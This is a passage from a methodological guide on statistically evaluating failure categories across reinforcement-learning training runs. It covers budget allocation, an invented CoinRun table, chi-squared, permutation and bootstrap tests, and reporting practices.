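The same arithmetic limits claims that a category appears in every run. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained agents with 50 seeds and estimated the probability that a new seed would reach a certain stage of the task in most test episodes. All 50 seeds did, which gave a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100%. By the same method, a category that appears in five runs out of five has an interval of 57% to 100%, so it could be absent from about four runs in ten.

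### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

Training another policy usually costs much more than testing an existing one for another episode. If the aim is to estimate a category's average rate for the recipe, the best number of episodes per run is

m = √((c_run / c_episode) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

where c_run is the cost of training one policy and c_episode is the cost of testing and labelling one episode. The formula balances two sources of error. Differences between runs shrink only with more runs, and sampling noise within runs shrinks with more episodes of any kind.

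If training a policy costs as much as 900 test episodes and ρ is 0.1, the best number of episodes per policy is √(900 × 9) = 90. A budget worth 9,900 episodes then covers ten policies with 90 episodes each. For a category with an average rate of 50%, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. With five policies, the same budget would cover 1,080 episodes each, six times as many in total, but the standard error would rise to 7.1 points.

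If the evaluator wants each category's share of failures, the formula should count failures instead of episodes. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes needs about ten episodes to produce one failure. If each failure therefore takes ten times the resources of an episode, the best number is about 28 failures per run, or roughly 280 episodes. The number drops further when a person has to reset a robot and label each video. If a run takes only as many resources as 25 failures and ρ is 0.3, the best number is about eight failures per run.

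The formula applies only to the recipe's average. An evaluator should test each run more times to measure ρ itself, describe each policy, or find rare categories.

### A model table

The next table shows how an evaluator might publish the counts for each run. It covers eight invented CoinRun agents, each tested until it had failed 100 times.

| Run | Episodes | Shortcut | Loss of direction | Mistimed jump |
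|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 480 | 64 | 26 | 10 |
| 3 | 530 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | 500 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 5 | 490 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 520 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | 500 | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| 8 | 470 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| All | 4,000 | 480 | 240 | 80 |

Run 4 fails about as often as the other runs, but mostly by losing direction. The last row doesn't show this difference. An interquartile mean wouldn't either, because it excludes the two highest and two lowest shortcut shares, which leaves a mean of 64.5%.

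#### Testing whether the runs share one distribution

A *chi-squared test* compares the observed counts with those expected if all eight policies had the same tendencies, which are about 60 shortcuts, 30 losses of direction and 10 mistimed jumps per run. For each cell, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. These values add up to 97.5. Chance alone would produce a sum above 23.7 only 5% of the time, so the runs almost certainly differ.

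Without run 4, the sum falls to 6.6, and chance alone would produce a larger sum nearly 90% of the time. The other seven runs are therefore compatible with a single distribution. That is worth reporting, but it doesn't justify omitting run 4 from the results. Observing one such run in eight is compatible with a true rate of such runs anywhere from below 1% to about 50%.

The test assumes that failures within a run are independent and ignores differences between levels. If every policy plays the same levels, a *permutation test* is better. The evaluator shuffles the labels among the runs separately for each level, recalculates the sum, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a sum at least as large as the original. For this test, "success" should count as a category, because the policies won't all fail on the same levels.

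With enough episodes, either test will detect differences too small to matter. Partly for this reason, Agarwal and colleagues discourage simple verdicts of "significant" or "not significant". An evaluator should also report ρ, which is about 0.1 for shortcuts in this table.

#### Resampling whole runs

Resampling whole runs gives an interval for the recipe's average shortcut share. Each repetition draws eight runs at random from the table, allowing repeats, and averages their shares. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval, which here is about 48% to 68%. Resampling the 800 failures individually would give 57% to 63%, which is too narrow because it treats the 100 failures in run 4, for example, as independent.

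Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals work with as few as ten runs but are too narrow with three. However, they pooled runs from 26 games and acknowledge that the method is less useful for a few runs on a single task. An evaluator with one task is closer to the situation Colas and colleagues describe. For the table above, an interval based on the t-distribution is 46% to 74%, wider than the bootstrap interval. It assumes roughly normal data, which run 4 makes doubtful, so the individual counts are more informative than either interval.

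#### What to publish with the counts

The table should include every run that the evaluator started. When Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of two algorithms with 30 runs instead of the original five, the scores varied more than the original paper had reported. They came closest to the published results when they picked the best five of their 30 runs. Five runs can also agree by luck, so this doesn't show that the original researchers picked theirs, but readers can't tell unless a paper accounts for all its runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* does this for its robot policies. For example, it states that Cowling trained 20 Diffusion Policy models on the untrimmed recordings and tested only ten, because the arm hardly ever moved.

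A reader also needs to know what the seed changed, which checkpoint the evaluator tested, and how the evaluator chose it. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the best score during training instead of the final score could change results by more than the real difference between algorithms.

Short time limits can make runs look more alike, because they cap how much a badly stuck agent can lose. Patterson and colleagues found this when they tested one algorithm on a simple driving task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. Short limits can also make failure categories harder to tell apart, as with SmolVLA's slow starts.

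The table should also have a column for failures that judges labelled "none of these", to show whether the taxonomy suits every run.

Publishing the seeds doesn't make up for a small number of runs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seeds doesn't show whether the algorithm would do well with different ones.

### When there is only one run

Many evaluators will have only one policy, because someone else trained it or a second run would cost too much. They can still make precise claims about that policy. If it took the shortcut in 62 of 100 failures, the 95% interval for the shortcut's share of that policy's failures is 52% to 71%, and more episodes would narrow the interval.

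One run that shows the failure also proves that the recipe can produce it, as with the Minecraft agent. Patterson and colleagues would call this a demonstration rather than a study of how an algorithm usually behaves. It is often enough to justify a warning or a search for the same failure in other policies.

One run provides very little evidence about how often a failure category occurs across runs. A category that occurs in one run in 20 has a 5% chance of appearing in the single run tested. At the usual 5% significance level, seeing the category therefore rules out only rates below 5%, and not seeing it rules out only rates above 95%.

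An evaluator can sometimes use the ρ from a similar recipe that others have retrained. If ρ is 0.1, the policy's 62% suggests that the recipe's average is very roughly between 30% and 90%. Recipes can differ widely in ρ, so this range only illustrates how uncertain the average is.

A fair report might read, "This checkpoint took the shortcut in 62 of 100 failures. We did not repeat the training, so we do not know how often agents from other runs of the same recipe would take it." This evidence would not support the broader claim that agents trained this way usually take the shortcut.

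### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Developers who can't repeat a large run may be able to repeat a smaller one, which can show whether a recipe is sensitive to its seed and suggest causes to look for. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze made it practical to train enough agents to discover the role of the colour channels.

However, the amount of variation may change with model size. It changed little in the jailbreak study, but a developer who had retrained only the smaller BERT in Jordan's experiments would have seriously underestimated the effect of the seed on the larger one. Retraining smaller models also can't establish which cases the large model will fail on.

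Another option is to keep the pretrained model and repeat only the post-training. This is the right test if developers will always start from the same pretrained weights, since those weights are then part of the recipe. It can't replace new pretraining runs. In the jailbreak study, an evaluator who compared only models post-trained from the same pretraining run would have wrongly concluded that fully retrained models comply with nearly the same prompts.

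Totals are affected less. Chang and colleagues estimate that, among models trained on the same dataset, the order of the post-training examples accounts for about 37% of the variance in overall compliance and the pretraining run accounts for the rest. Repeating only the post-training would therefore capture about 60% of the true standard deviation. The standard deviation measured this way is a useful lower bound, but a rough one because their estimates have wide intervals.

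Of the substitutes for more runs, extra checkpoints take the least compute, but they are the weakest because they all come from one run. They are more useful when an evaluator already has several runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports that the scores of agents trained with DQN typically fluctuated by 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints, and that runs appeared to differ more when each was scored by its final checkpoint alone instead of smoothed over several. Smoothing removes much of this fluctuation, but developers deploy a single checkpoint, so the table should also show how that checkpoint fails.
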